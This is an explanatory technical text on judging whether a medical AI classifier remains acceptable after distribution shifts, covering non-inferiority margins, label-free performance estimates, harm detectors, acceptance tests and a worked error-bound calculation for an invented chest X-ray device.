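A margin is the largest drop in performance from validation that the people responsible agree in advance to accept. Drug regulators have long experience with margins, because many trials try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out how to justify them, and the FDA has its own guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). Both concern medicines, so they can guide the reasoning behind a margin for an AI device but don't supply the number.

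The usual starting point is what the comparator achieves. The European draft gives the example of an existing drug that beats placebo by 10 to 16 points. A new drug that is at most 4 points worse than the existing one keeps at least 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the benefit. The invented device can similarly be compared with care that doesn't use it. If emergency doctors would find 70% of collapsed lungs on their own first look, a device whose sensitivity had dropped to 65% would find fewer than they would.

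But the agency warns that preserving a fraction of the benefit is not enough to justify a margin clinically. If a treatment is very effective, losing a large part of its effect may still be unacceptable. The margin also has to reflect what the loss means for patients, and the draft recommends consulting clinical experts or patient representatives.

For the invented device, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% means 25 more missed collapsed lungs per 10,000 images. If a radiologist reads every image within the hour, most of these patients face a short delay. If nobody else looks at the images until the next morning, the misses are much more dangerous. Two hospitals could therefore reasonably choose different margins for the same device.

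The Swedish screening trial shows how to tie a margin to an outcome that matters to patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two people. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include cancers that the readers missed. They decided in advance to accept a rise of at most 20% in that rate.

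According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 participants with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI passed because the upper confidence limit, an 18% increase, was below the 20% margin. At the rate seen without AI, that margin corresponds to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 participants, a number that patients and doctors can discuss.

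The European draft also strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after seeing the data, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the choice. If the manufacturer of the invented device computes a bound of 11.5% and only then sets a ceiling of 12%, a reviewer has good reason to suspect the manufacturer of choosing the ceiling to fit the bound.

The manufacturer also should not choose a margin because it is achievable. When no trial of a feasible size could exclude a harmful loss, the draft recommends admitting this instead of widening the margin until a trial can succeed. By the same reasoning, if label-free bounds for a device never fall below 11%, that does not justify a 12% ceiling. The agency also rejects wider margins based on undemonstrated advantages, so a manufacturer could not justify more missed cases by assuming that its device saves radiologists time.

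### Small losses that add up

A margin limits the loss of performance only relative to a baseline. If each accepted loss resets the baseline, a device can deteriorate well beyond the margin without failing a test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep.

Suppose the invented device's sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%, 72% and then 68% over three scanner updates. Each 4-point loss is within the 5-point margin if the manufacturer compares each result with the last accepted one, but the device fails after the second update if each result is compared with the original validation.

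Feng and colleagues simulated this problem for software updates. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity, alternating between the two, and 1.25 points better on the other. The margin was 5 points for both. Sensitivity ended at 71.5% when the test compared each proposal with the last accepted version, and at 77.9% when it compared each proposal with the original. A classifier that never changed had a sensitivity of 78.8%.

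However, the original version is not always the best baseline. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately worsened and improved. When they were compared only with the original, the classifier lost much of its earlier gain and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% when they were compared with the last accepted version. Feng and colleagues' own policies avoided both problems. The simpler one requires each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously accepted version. For the invented device, this would mean keeping the validation result as a permanent baseline and adding a stricter one if a later repair improves performance.

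*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that statistical protections against bio-creep control the rate of mistakes only if the data distribution stays the same, which a shift alarm puts in doubt. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of different versions change over time, sensitivity under one protective policy ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the original classifier, although the average gap over the whole run was only 2.5 points.

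### Estimating sensitivity without labels

If total error is the wrong quantity, a manufacturer might try to estimate sensitivity and specificity directly from unlabeled images. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for this that estimate the full confusion matrix, the table of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-flags.

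Their most accurate method overall uses the classifier's confidence in each answer. It treats flagged and unflagged images separately:

1. In validation, 400 of the invented device's 1,100 flags were correct, or 36.4%. The method finds the confidence level that 36.4% of the flagged validation images exceed. It does the same for the unflagged images, of which 98.9% were correct.
2. After the shift, the method counts how many new images exceed each level and treats those shares as the new shares of correct answers.
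3. Suppose the device now flags 1,000 of 10,000 images, and 30% of these exceed their level. The estimate is 300 correct flags and 700 false alarms. If 98.5% of the 9,000 unflagged images exceed theirs, the estimate is 135 missed cases.
4. Estimated sensitivity is 300 ÷ (300 + 135), or 69%. Estimated total error is 8.35%.

In this example, total error has barely moved from its validation value of 8%, while sensitivity has dropped by 11 points, so the finer estimate would be very useful if it were accurate. But a small mistake in one input can change the sensitivity estimate a lot. If the true share of correct answers among unflagged images is 98% instead of 98.5%, the device misses 180 cases and its sensitivity is 62.5%, more than six points lower than estimated, while total error rises by less than half a point.

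Flühmann and colleagues tested their methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, which together contain almost 500,000 images. For each collection, they trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They compared estimated with true performance on held-out images from the same collection and on the other two collections.

Li and colleagues built a related tool called MOVAL, which adjusts the confidence scores for each diagnosis separately and averages the results of several estimation methods. In one test, they trained a classifier to sort skin lesions into seven types and applied it to seven collections from elsewhere. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true performance, in percentage points.

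| Quantity | Flühmann and colleagues, same collection | Flühmann and colleagues, other collections | Li and colleagues, seven other skin collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (100% minus total error) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Sensitivity | 4.0 | 10.5 | 23.0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |

In all three settings, estimates of sensitivity were much less accurate than estimates of total error. Their typical errors of 10 or 23 points are far too large to tell whether the invented device has stayed within its 5-point margin for sensitivity. Flühmann and colleagues call their estimates reliable, and these clearly improve on an earlier method, which was wrong by 48 points on average about the share of correct flags in other collections. MOVAL also roughly halved the gap between estimated and true sensitivity compared with unadjusted confidence scores.

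Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to chest X-rays, mostly those that showed fluid around the lungs, so that the classifier learned to use the bars as a shortcut. They then simulated shifts with test sets in which the bars were a less reliable sign of fluid. The estimates of performance fell, but by less than true performance did. Rosenfeld and Garg had found that estimates of total error could be too optimistic in the same way.

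The team also varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, starting from 38%. The classifier's true sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, but the methods based on the confusion matrix wrongly estimated that they had changed. Simpler methods estimated those two measures well but failed to estimate the share of flags that were correct. A hospital would need to know what kind of shift had occurred to choose between the methods, and an input alarm doesn't show that.

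A method's success on artificial shifts is also a poor guide to its success on real ones. Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on software that outlines stroke damage in brain scans. MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity were off by 2.8 points on average under 83 artificial distortions, but by 29.3 points on real scans from 12 other scanners. A manufacturer that checked such a method only by blurring or brightening its validation images could greatly overestimate the method's accuracy after a scanner update.

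Both methods produce estimates, not bounds. Subtracting the average mistake from an estimate does not make it a bound, because individual mistakes can be much larger and the next shift may differ from those tested. Li and colleagues accept, as Rosenfeld and Garg do, that no guarantee is possible without assumptions about the shift. They expect that certain assumptions would allow a bound on the estimation error, but leave the proof to future work.

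They recommend manual review or additional labels if estimated performance falls below the acceptance limit, different confidence scores give conflicting estimates, or the estimated mix of diagnoses has changed substantially. For the invented device, an estimated sensitivity of 69% would therefore be a good reason to start collecting labels. An estimate of 78% would be above the 75% floor, but with errors of this size, it would not show that the device was still finding enough collapsed lungs.

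## Acceptance tests that presume harm until it is excluded

The choice of statistical test determines whether harm or safety must be demonstrated after a shift alarm, and this matters most when the data collected since the alarm are too limited to be conclusive.

### Two opposite presumptions

A statistical test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be surprising if it were true. Let S be the device's error on source data, T its error on target data and m the margin. For the invented device, S is 8% and m is 4 percentage points, so S + m is the 12% ceiling.

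| | Harm detector | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | T ≤ S + m (the shift is benign) | T > S + m (the shift is harmful) |
| Action if the data contradict it | Raise an alarm | Keep the device in ordinary use |
| Mistake that the test limits, usually to 5% | An alarm over a benign shift | Acceptance of a harmful shift |
| Result when data are scarce | Usually no alarm | Usually no acceptance |

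Statisticians call this kind of acceptance test a non-inferiority test. The Swedish breast screening trial used one, so failing to find a rise in interval cancers would not alone have been enough to pass.

Each test limits only one kind of mistake. A harm detector with a 5% limit on false alarms will rarely interrupt the use of a working device, but it could meet that limit while missing every harmful shift.

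### How a detector can stay silent during harm

Suppose the scanner update has doubled the hypothetical device's error to 16%, and the hospital obtains true diagnoses for 50 randomly chosen images. A harm detector with a 5% limit on false alarms raises an alarm only after at least 11 mistakes, because a device with an error of exactly 12% makes 11 or more mistakes in 3% of such samples and 10 or more in 7%. At 16% error, the device makes eight mistakes on average, and the detector raises no alarm 83% of the time.

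An acceptance test on the same 50 images would keep the device in use only if it made at most one mistake. A device with a 16% error rate would pass in about 0.2% of samples. But a good device, with an error rate still at 8%, would also usually fail, passing in only 8% of samples.

If the device makes four mistakes in the 50 images, the same rate as in validation, neither test is conclusive, because the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. A hospital that used only the harm detector would see no alarm and might think the device had passed a check.

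The absence of an alarm would be good evidence that the device's error rate is no higher than 12% if the detector almost always raised an alarm above that rate. With labels, a statistician can calculate the detection rate and improve it by adding more labels. Without labels, the detection rate depends on how the shift changed the images and the device's mistakes, which the hospital is trying to find out.

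### Tracking harm with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their harm detector for a stream of labeled cases. It uses the validation data to compute an upper confidence limit on the source error. After each new label, it updates a lower confidence limit on the target error and raises an alarm once this limit exceeds the source limit plus the margin. A user can replace the source limit and margin with a fixed ceiling such as 12%.

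The test's confidence limits are valid at all times simultaneously, so a hospital can check the result after every patient and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level. If the shift is benign, the test will most likely run forever without an alarm, because it has no rule for stopping and concluding that the device is safe.

The method also works when the error drifts over time, but it then tests the average error since monitoring began. This average can hide a recent jump. If the invented device reads 1,000 images with an error of 8% and then 500 with an error of 16%, its average error is 10.7%, which is below the ceiling. Starting a new test on the date of the scanner update avoids the problem. If nobody knows when the change happened, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every point in time.

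### Tracking harm without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted this method for cases where no target labels arrive. They train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. They then use labeled source data to choose a cutoff for the predicted error above which most cases have a high actual error. The detector counts how many new inputs exceed the cutoff and raises an alarm if their share has risen enough.

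The guarantee against false alarms assumes that low-error cases the second model wrongly marks as high-error are no more common than they were in the source data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But the assumption does not protect against missed harm. To obtain a lower limit on the number of serious errors, the method counts only those that the second model marks. Leaving out the unmarked errors keeps the limit valid, because they can only make the true number higher, but it also means that a shift can cause any number of them without triggering an alarm.

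The scanner update could cause errors of this kind. If the new software smooths away the edge of a collapsed lung, a second model trained on the old images would probably predict a low error for the new image.

In tests with artificial shifts on four datasets, the detector caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also tested it on natural differences between US states and years, with classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. There, about 2% of its alarms were false, but it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm did not prove that a shift was harmless. The study counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts probably raised error only slightly.

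### Detectors based on disagreement

Other detectors look at how easily alternative classifiers can disagree with the one in use. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. Sampling from this range gives many alternative sets of answers.
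2. **Calibrate.** D3M draws a batch of familiar cases, generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's own answers. It repeats this 1,000 times.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabeled cases. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, for example, 90% of the recorded values.

The team tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. When they trained the model on earlier patients and applied it to later ones, its performance barely changed and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M detected the decline about as well as the best competing methods.

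On three public datasets where the classifier was known to do worse on the new data, the detection rate depended heavily on the number of new cases:

| New cases in each batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Lymph node images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

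With 20 heart patients, D3M raised an alarm in a quarter of runs, although the classifier had become worse in all of them. This rate is somewhat favorable to D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which its false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%.

The team proved that more cases do not always help an idealized version of D3M detect a harmful shift. Sometimes the alternative classifiers can already disagree with the device as much on familiar data as on new data. A harmful shift then does not raise the maximum disagreement, and the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate however large the batch is. The theory also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it does not cover concept shift.

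*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a related detector, CALD, for tabular foundation models. These models learn from millions of artificial tables and can then classify new rows, such as patient records, from a set of labeled examples without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to answer correctly on a small labeled set of familiar cases while contradicting the model's earlier answers on the new batch. These goals conflict if the new cases resemble the familiar ones, but the model can meet both more easily if the new cases are different, so CALD raises an alarm when the retrained model does unusually well on the familiar set.

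CALD's null hypothesis is that the inputs have not shifted at all, so neither an alarm nor the absence of one directly shows whether a shift is harmful. The team tested it on 14 datasets, including seven on which accuracy had fallen by more than 4.8 points. With a model called TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of the batches in six of those seven. With another model, TabPFN, it flagged only 19% of batches of lymph node images from another hospital, although accuracy had fallen by about 9 points. CALD flagged every batch of those images with TabICL, so the harm was detectable.

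CALD also raised false alarms. On hospital readmission data for diabetes patients, it flagged at least 92% of batches with either model, although accuracy had risen by about 2 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only if the shift makes the kinds of cases the model gets wrong more or less common, while CALD reacts to changes anywhere in the inputs. They conclude that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly.

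### An acceptance test without target labels

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) reversed the presumption by assuming that the classifier has become unacceptably worse and trying to rule this out without target labels.

1. **Signals.** For each input, the filter computes 12 numbers from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two leading answers.
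2. **Correctness estimator.** The developer sets aside some labeled source data and uses it to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts the signals into a probability that the classifier's answer is correct.
3. **Estimated accuracy.** The filter averages these probabilities over the labeled test data and over the new data.
4. **Non-inferiority test.** The null hypothesis is that the average on the new data is lower by more than the margin. If a one-sided t-test rejects this, the output is SUITABLE. Otherwise it is INCONCLUSIVE.

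The filter has no output for "unsuitable". It returns INCONCLUSIVE both for a device that has failed and for a good device with too few images to prove that it is good.

The invented device was right on 92% of the validation images, so a 4-point margin requires an accuracy of at least 88%. Suppose the estimator's average is 92% on 2,000 validation images and 90% on 2,000 new ones, and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error, which measures chance variation in the difference between the two averages, is then about 0.5 points. The new average is 2 points above the minimum, or about four standard errors, so the output is SUITABLE. With only 100 new images, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the same average gives INCONCLUSIVE.

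### What the filter's guarantee requires

The t-test limits mistakes about the estimator's average, which may differ from the device's accuracy. In the example, suppose the true accuracy on the new images is 86%, so the estimator overstates it by 4 points. The device has failed, but the filter would accept it in about 36% of samples of 100 images and more than 99% of samples of 2,000. Additional unlabeled images make the wrong decision more likely here because they measure the estimator's average more precisely without correcting the overstatement.

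Pouget and colleagues show that a corrected margin restores the guarantee:

corrected margin = margin + overestimate on source data − overestimate on target data

In the example, the corrected margin is 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 points. The estimated accuracy on the new images would then have to be at least 92%, because the estimator gives 92% when the true accuracy is 88%. The actual estimate is 90%, which is too low to pass.

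The guarantee also requires independent, representative samples and normally distributed averages. Normality is a reasonable approximation with thousands of images. The overestimate on target data is harder to establish, because measuring it requires target labels. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee unless the overestimate is known, and they recommend that developers periodically collect a small labeled sample from a user. With 100 labels, the measured overestimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as the device's margin. The corrected test treats the overestimate as known exactly, so its 5% limit does not account for this uncertainty.

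Labeled source data may be enough in one situation, when the new patients are a subgroup of those in the source data. Developers can calibrate the estimator to be accurate for many subgroups at once. This could help a hospital that starts to see more elderly patients, but it would not help after the scanner update, because the source data contain no images from the new software.

The filter also handles only covariate shift, and the team tested it only with accuracy as the metric. The invented device's sensitivity could therefore fall sharply even when the filter correctly returns SUITABLE.

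### How the filter performed

The team tested the filter on three collections from WILDS, a set of benchmarks for realistic shifts: satellite images from different years and regions, microscope images of cells from different experiments, and online comments that mentioned different social groups. The team used a margin of zero and did not correct it, because the labels needed to do so may not be available in practice. With a 5% limit, average false acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 3.1%. The filter did not accept the classifier in any of the about 8,400 satellite image comparisons where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points.

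These results are encouraging, but they cover fewer separate shifts than comparisons. The nearly 29,000 comparisons on satellite images reused 46 overlapping groups of images and three trained classifiers.

The zero margin also made overestimates less damaging. The estimator often overestimated accuracy on the new data, and the error grew as true accuracy fell. With a zero margin, the filter can still reach the right decision if the estimate falls too. If the invented device's accuracy drops by 6 points to 86% and the estimate drops by only 3 points to 89%, the filter returns INCONCLUSIVE. With the 4-point margin, 89% is above the minimum, so the filter would accept the device, given enough images. In a separate experiment with a 5-point margin, Pouget and colleagues found a higher rate of false acceptance, which they attributed to the estimator's poor calibration on the new data.

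A zero margin would rarely be practical for a device whose performance has stayed the same. On the satellite images, the filter consistently accepted the classifier in over 80% of comparisons only when accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the new data.

### The rule for a bound

A label-free bound can serve directly as an acceptance test. For the invented device and a bound with 95% confidence, the rule is:

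- If the bound is at most 12%, accept the device.
- If the bound is above 12%, conclude nothing.

If the bound's assumption is true, the rule accepts a harmful shift at most 5% of the time. A harmful shift puts the true error above 12%, and the rule accepts it only if the bound is 12% or less, which is below the true error. A valid 95% bound falls below the true error in at most 5% of samples.

A high upper bound does not prove harm. A bound of 20% means that the error is probably no higher than 20%, and it could still be 8%. Proving harm requires a lower bound above 12%, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use labels to compute a lower bound. But a high upper bound does not clear the device either, so the hospital still has to restrict it, suspend it or collect labels.

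The share of accepted devices that are safe can also be well below 95%, though the two figures are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital has 200 shift alarms, 100 from harmful shifts and 100 from benign ones. The bound falls below the ceiling in 5 of the harmful cases and, because bounds are often loose, in only 30 of the benign ones. The hospital then accepts 35 devices, of which 5 (14%) are harmful. If the bound fell below the ceiling in only 10 of the benign cases, a third of the accepted devices would be harmful. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the test seldom accepts safe devices.

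### Fixing the test before the alarm

The 5% limit applies to one bound, computed once, under rules that nobody changed after seeing the result. The manufacturer must therefore choose the method, the ceiling, the confidence level and the data window (the set of images used in the calculation) before an alarm occurs.

Testing repeatedly until the device passes can greatly increase the risk of false acceptance. Suppose the device's true error is just above 12%, and the manufacturer computes a new 95% bound each week from fresh images until one falls below the ceiling. If the chance of false acceptance is 5% each week, the chance of a false acceptance within 10 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each calculation also includes the earlier images, the results are correlated and the total risk is usually smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

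Trying several methods can also raise the chance of false acceptance. If the manufacturer computes five valid bounds from the same images and uses the lowest, the chance can reach 25%. If it uses the highest, the chance stays within 5% as long as at least one bound is valid.

The choice of method can matter even more when some methods are bad. Pouget and colleagues also ran their filter with one signal at a time on the shifted satellite images. The false acceptance rate was 0.8% with a signal called energy, which summarizes the classifier's raw scores, and 81% with the standard deviation of those scores. A manufacturer that kept trying signals until the output was SUITABLE would probably end up with one like the standard deviation.

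The other choices leave as much room for adjustment. If lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% reduces the bound from 12.6% to 11.4%, the device passes, but the test then allows false acceptance in up to 20% of samples. The manufacturer could also see that the first week after the update raised the bound and then exclude that week as a "settling-in period". There may be a good technical reason for excluding it, but a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the manufacturer had that reason before seeing the result.

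Researchers face the same problem. The main CALD results use a training setting selected with the help of data from known shifts. The paper acknowledges that its false alarm guarantee does not cover this selection, and reports that a setting fixed in advance gave similar average detection.

A manufacturer that needs several looks can plan for them. The simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among them, so that each of 10 looks uses a 99.5% bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that such corrections can be too cautious when the looks share data. Pouget and colleagues suggest two methods from clinical trials: Pocock's, which uses the same standard at every look, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which demands stronger evidence at early looks. None of these corrections helps if the bound rests on a false assumption. If the manufacturer has labels, it could also use confidence limits that remain valid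 however often it looks.

The manufacturer of the hypothetical device could put the rule in its surveillance plan before release. After any update to a scanner's software, the manufacturer would compute the one bound named in the plan, at 95% confidence, from the first 2,000 images and compare it once with the ceiling. If the bound exceeded the ceiling, the manufacturer would start collecting labels instead of trying another bound.

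## Computing a bound for the example device

The acceptance rule compares an error bound with the 12% ceiling. This example uses the bound that Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023, because its formula is short and researchers were still refining the method in 2025 and 2026. The bound is the device's validation error plus two allowances, one for the effect of the shift and one for chance variation in the samples.

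### The identity behind the bound

A classifier's error is the rate at which its answers differ from the true labels. A similar rate can be calculated for any two labeling rules, including two classifiers. The disagreement discrepancy is how often two rules disagree on target data, minus how often they disagree on source data. If one rule is the device and the other is the true labeling, these two rates are the device's target error and source error. The discrepancy is then the difference between the two errors, so:

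target error = source error + discrepancy between the device and the true labeling

This identity holds without any assumption. If the scanner update has raised the invented device's error from 8% to 13%, the discrepancy is 5 points; if the error has fallen to 7%, the discrepancy is −1 point.

The manufacturer knows the source error but can't measure the discrepancy without the missing target labels. To compute a bound, it has to replace the discrepancy with a quantity that is at least as large and does not depend on those labels.

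### A critic in place of the true labels

Rosenfeld and Garg's solution is to train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the device on source data and disagrees with it on target data, each as much as possible. The critic represents a bad case, so it does not have to be good at diagnosing collapsed lungs. If its answers were the true labels, the device's error would have risen by the critic's discrepancy.

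The critic is trained to make its discrepancy with the device as large as possible. The patients' true diagnoses were not chosen that way, so the critic's discrepancy should be at least as large as that of the true labeling. The bound depends on this assumption, which no one can confirm from unlabeled images.

The critic also has to be simple. A classifier that could fit any pattern might agree with the device on every old image and disagree with it on every new one, and the bound would then exceed 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics. The device's neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a linear critic classifies the image by adding these numbers up with different weights.

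If each image had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, and each critic would be a straight line. Many lines would divide the old images almost exactly as the device does. If all of these lines also divided the new images nearly as the device does, the discrepancy would be small. But if one of them cut through the middle of the new images, the device could be wrong on half of them, and the bound would be high.

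The critic can use either the network's internal representation of an image or only the device's final scores. Using only the final scores usually gives a smaller error bound because there are fewer critics to choose from, but the smaller choice also makes a bad case easier to miss. If the device produces a single score for each image, a linear critic that uses only this score can do little more than move the threshold.

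Older bounds required a search for the largest disagreement between any two classifiers of a given type. They were hard to compute and often too high to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg's search is narrower because one of the two classifiers is always the device. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) develops a related idea that makes more use of the training labels. Within a small tolerance, it requires a classifier to disagree with each candidate labeling rule on the new inputs no more often than that candidate is wrong on the training data. A candidate that fits the training labels well therefore limits the classifier more tightly than one that fits them badly.

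### Training the critic

For a device with only two possible answers, ordinary training software is enough:

1. **Divide the images.** The manufacturer splits the images from before the update, and those from after it, into a training set and a measurement set.
2. **Assign training labels.** Each old training image gets the device's own answer. Each new training image gets the opposite answer.
3. **Train.** The manufacturer trains a linear classifier on these labels, giving the old and new sets equal total weight.
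4. **Repeat.** It trains more critics with different starting points and settings, and keeps the one with the largest discrepancy on images outside the training set. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, chose from 30 critics for each dataset.
5. **Measure.** It counts how often the chosen critic disagrees with the device on the old and new measurement images.

None of these steps uses a diagnosis, so the manufacturer can train the critic on unlabeled images from before the update. It can save its labeled validation images for measurement, where it needs the labels to calculate the source error.

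If the new images look just like the old ones, the training labels conflict and no critic can achieve a large discrepancy. A critic can often fit both sets of labels when the new images are easy to tell apart from the old. The CALD detector uses the same conflict to raise an alarm, but here the result is a number in percentage points.

After a mild scanner update, some new images will still look like old ones. Mishra and Liu found that the conflicting labels can then produce critics that disagree with the device more than necessary, which makes the bound too high. Their version trains another classifier to tell old images from new ones, then gives less weight to disagreement on new images that look like old ones.

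A poorly trained critic is more dangerous, because it makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, warn that underestimating the largest possible discrepancy makes a bound look tight when it may be false. They also found a flaw in the usual training method, but it affects only classifiers with more than two classes.

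### Why the measurement needs separate images

A critic can partly memorize its training images, including the reversed answers for the new images. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the average discrepancy was 83 points on the training images and 33 points on other images. A bound based on the training images would be far too high to be useful.

The source error must be measured on source images that are new to both the device and the critic. The device probably performs better on the images its developers trained it on, so using those images would make the bound too low.

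When the manufacturer chooses among several critics, the largest of 30 measured discrepancies is probably inflated by luck. The inflation raises the bound, so the bound is still safe to use. With enough data, the manufacturer can avoid the inflation by choosing the critic on one set of images and measuring its discrepancy on another, as Rosenfeld and Garg suggest for a similar choice between training methods.

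### The formula

Let nS and nT be the numbers of source and target images in the measurement sets. Let δ be the accepted risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound too low, so that δ = 0.01 means 99% confidence. If the assumption about the critic is true, then with probability at least 1 − δ the target error is no higher than:

source error + measured discrepancy + √[(nS + 4nT) × ln(1/δ) ÷ (2 × nS × nT)]

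The last part is the sampling term, where ln is the natural logarithm. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent quantities, each with a fixed range, is likely to be from its true value.

To apply the inequality, Rosenfeld and Garg give each image a score. A target image scores 1 if the critic disagrees with the device and 0 otherwise. A source image scores 1 if the device is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1 if the device is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The average source score plus the average target score equals the source error plus the measured discrepancy.

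Source scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of target scores. Hoeffding's inequality uses the square of the range, which is why the formula contains a 4. The sampling term can also be written as:

√[(4/nS + 1/nT) × ln(1/δ) ÷ 2]

In this version, a shortage of source images loosens the bound more than an equal shortage of target images. The inequality also requires the images to be independent. If 20,000 radiographs come from 4,000 patients, many of them X-rayed daily in intensive care, they contain less information than 20,000 independent radiographs would.

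### Two samples and two verdicts

Suppose the manufacturer has 5,000 labeled source images and 2,000 unlabeled target images. The device is wrong on 400 source images (8%). The critic disagrees with the device on 100 source images (2%) and 60 target images (3%), so the measured discrepancy is 1 point. The manufacturer uses δ = 0.01, the value in most of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments.

The sampling term is √[(4/5,000 + 1/2,000) × 4.605 ÷ 2] = √0.00299, or about 5.5 points. The bound is therefore 14.5%. The second column of results assumes the same rates but 20,000 images of each kind.

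| | 5,000 source and 2,000 target images | 20,000 source and 20,000 target images |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Measured discrepancy | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Sampling term | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Bound | 14.5% | 11.4% |
| Verdict with a 12% ceiling | No conclusion | Accept |

The device and the measured rates are the same in both columns, so the verdict depends entirely on the number of images.

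The smaller sample could not have led to acceptance, whatever the new images looked like. The device is one of the possible linear critics, and its discrepancy is zero because it never disagrees with itself. If the manufacturer includes it among the candidates, the measured discrepancy cannot be negative, so the lowest possible bound is 8% + 5.5 points = 13.5%. The manufacturer could have calculated this before the scanner update.

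The surveillance plan suggested for this device has the same problem. It uses 95% confidence and the first 2,000 images after an update. With 5,000 source images, the sampling term would be 4.4 points and the lowest possible bound 12.4%, so every alarm would lead to label collection. With a measured discrepancy of 1 point, the manufacturer would need about 40,000 source images to accept the device.

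The 11.4% bound covers only total error, so sensitivity could be as low as 12% if false alarms still make up 7% of images.

The calculation also assumes that the same rule determines the true labels of old and new images. Mishra and Liu give a more general formula for when the rule changes. It adds a term for the lowest combined error on source and target data that any single classifier of the permitted type could achieve. If this term were 1 percentage point, the bound would rise from 11.4% to 12.4%, above the ceiling. Measuring the term requires target labels, so in practice Mishra and Liu set it to zero, as Rosenfeld and Garg do.

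### More images and longer waits

The next table shows how the bound depends on the number of images, with the same source error, measured discrepancy and 99% confidence.

| Source images | 2,000 target images | 6,000 target images | 20,000 target images | Unlimited target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.5% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| 20,000 | 13.0% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 100,000 | 12.5% | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

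With 5,000 source images, the bound never falls below the ceiling, however many target images are collected. About 5,200 target images are enough if there are 20,000 source images. A large validation set is a better way to lower the bound than waiting for more target images, because the manufacturer can collect and label source images before the device is released, when no patient depends on the result.

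Target images only become available as hospitals examine patients. If the hospitals with the new scanner software take 200 chest radiographs a day, they need 10 days for 2,000 images, 30 days for 6,000 and 100 days for 20,000. Training the critic requires additional target images.

If the device stays in ordinary use during the wait and its error has doubled to 16%, it makes about 480 extra mistakes in the first 30 days and 1,600 in 100 days. Combining images from more hospitals would shorten the wait, but a badly affected scanner at one hospital could then go unnoticed in the average.

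A better training method for the critic would not solve this problem. If Mishra and Liu's version halved the measured discrepancy to 0.5 points, the bound from the smaller sample would fall only from 14.5% to 14%.

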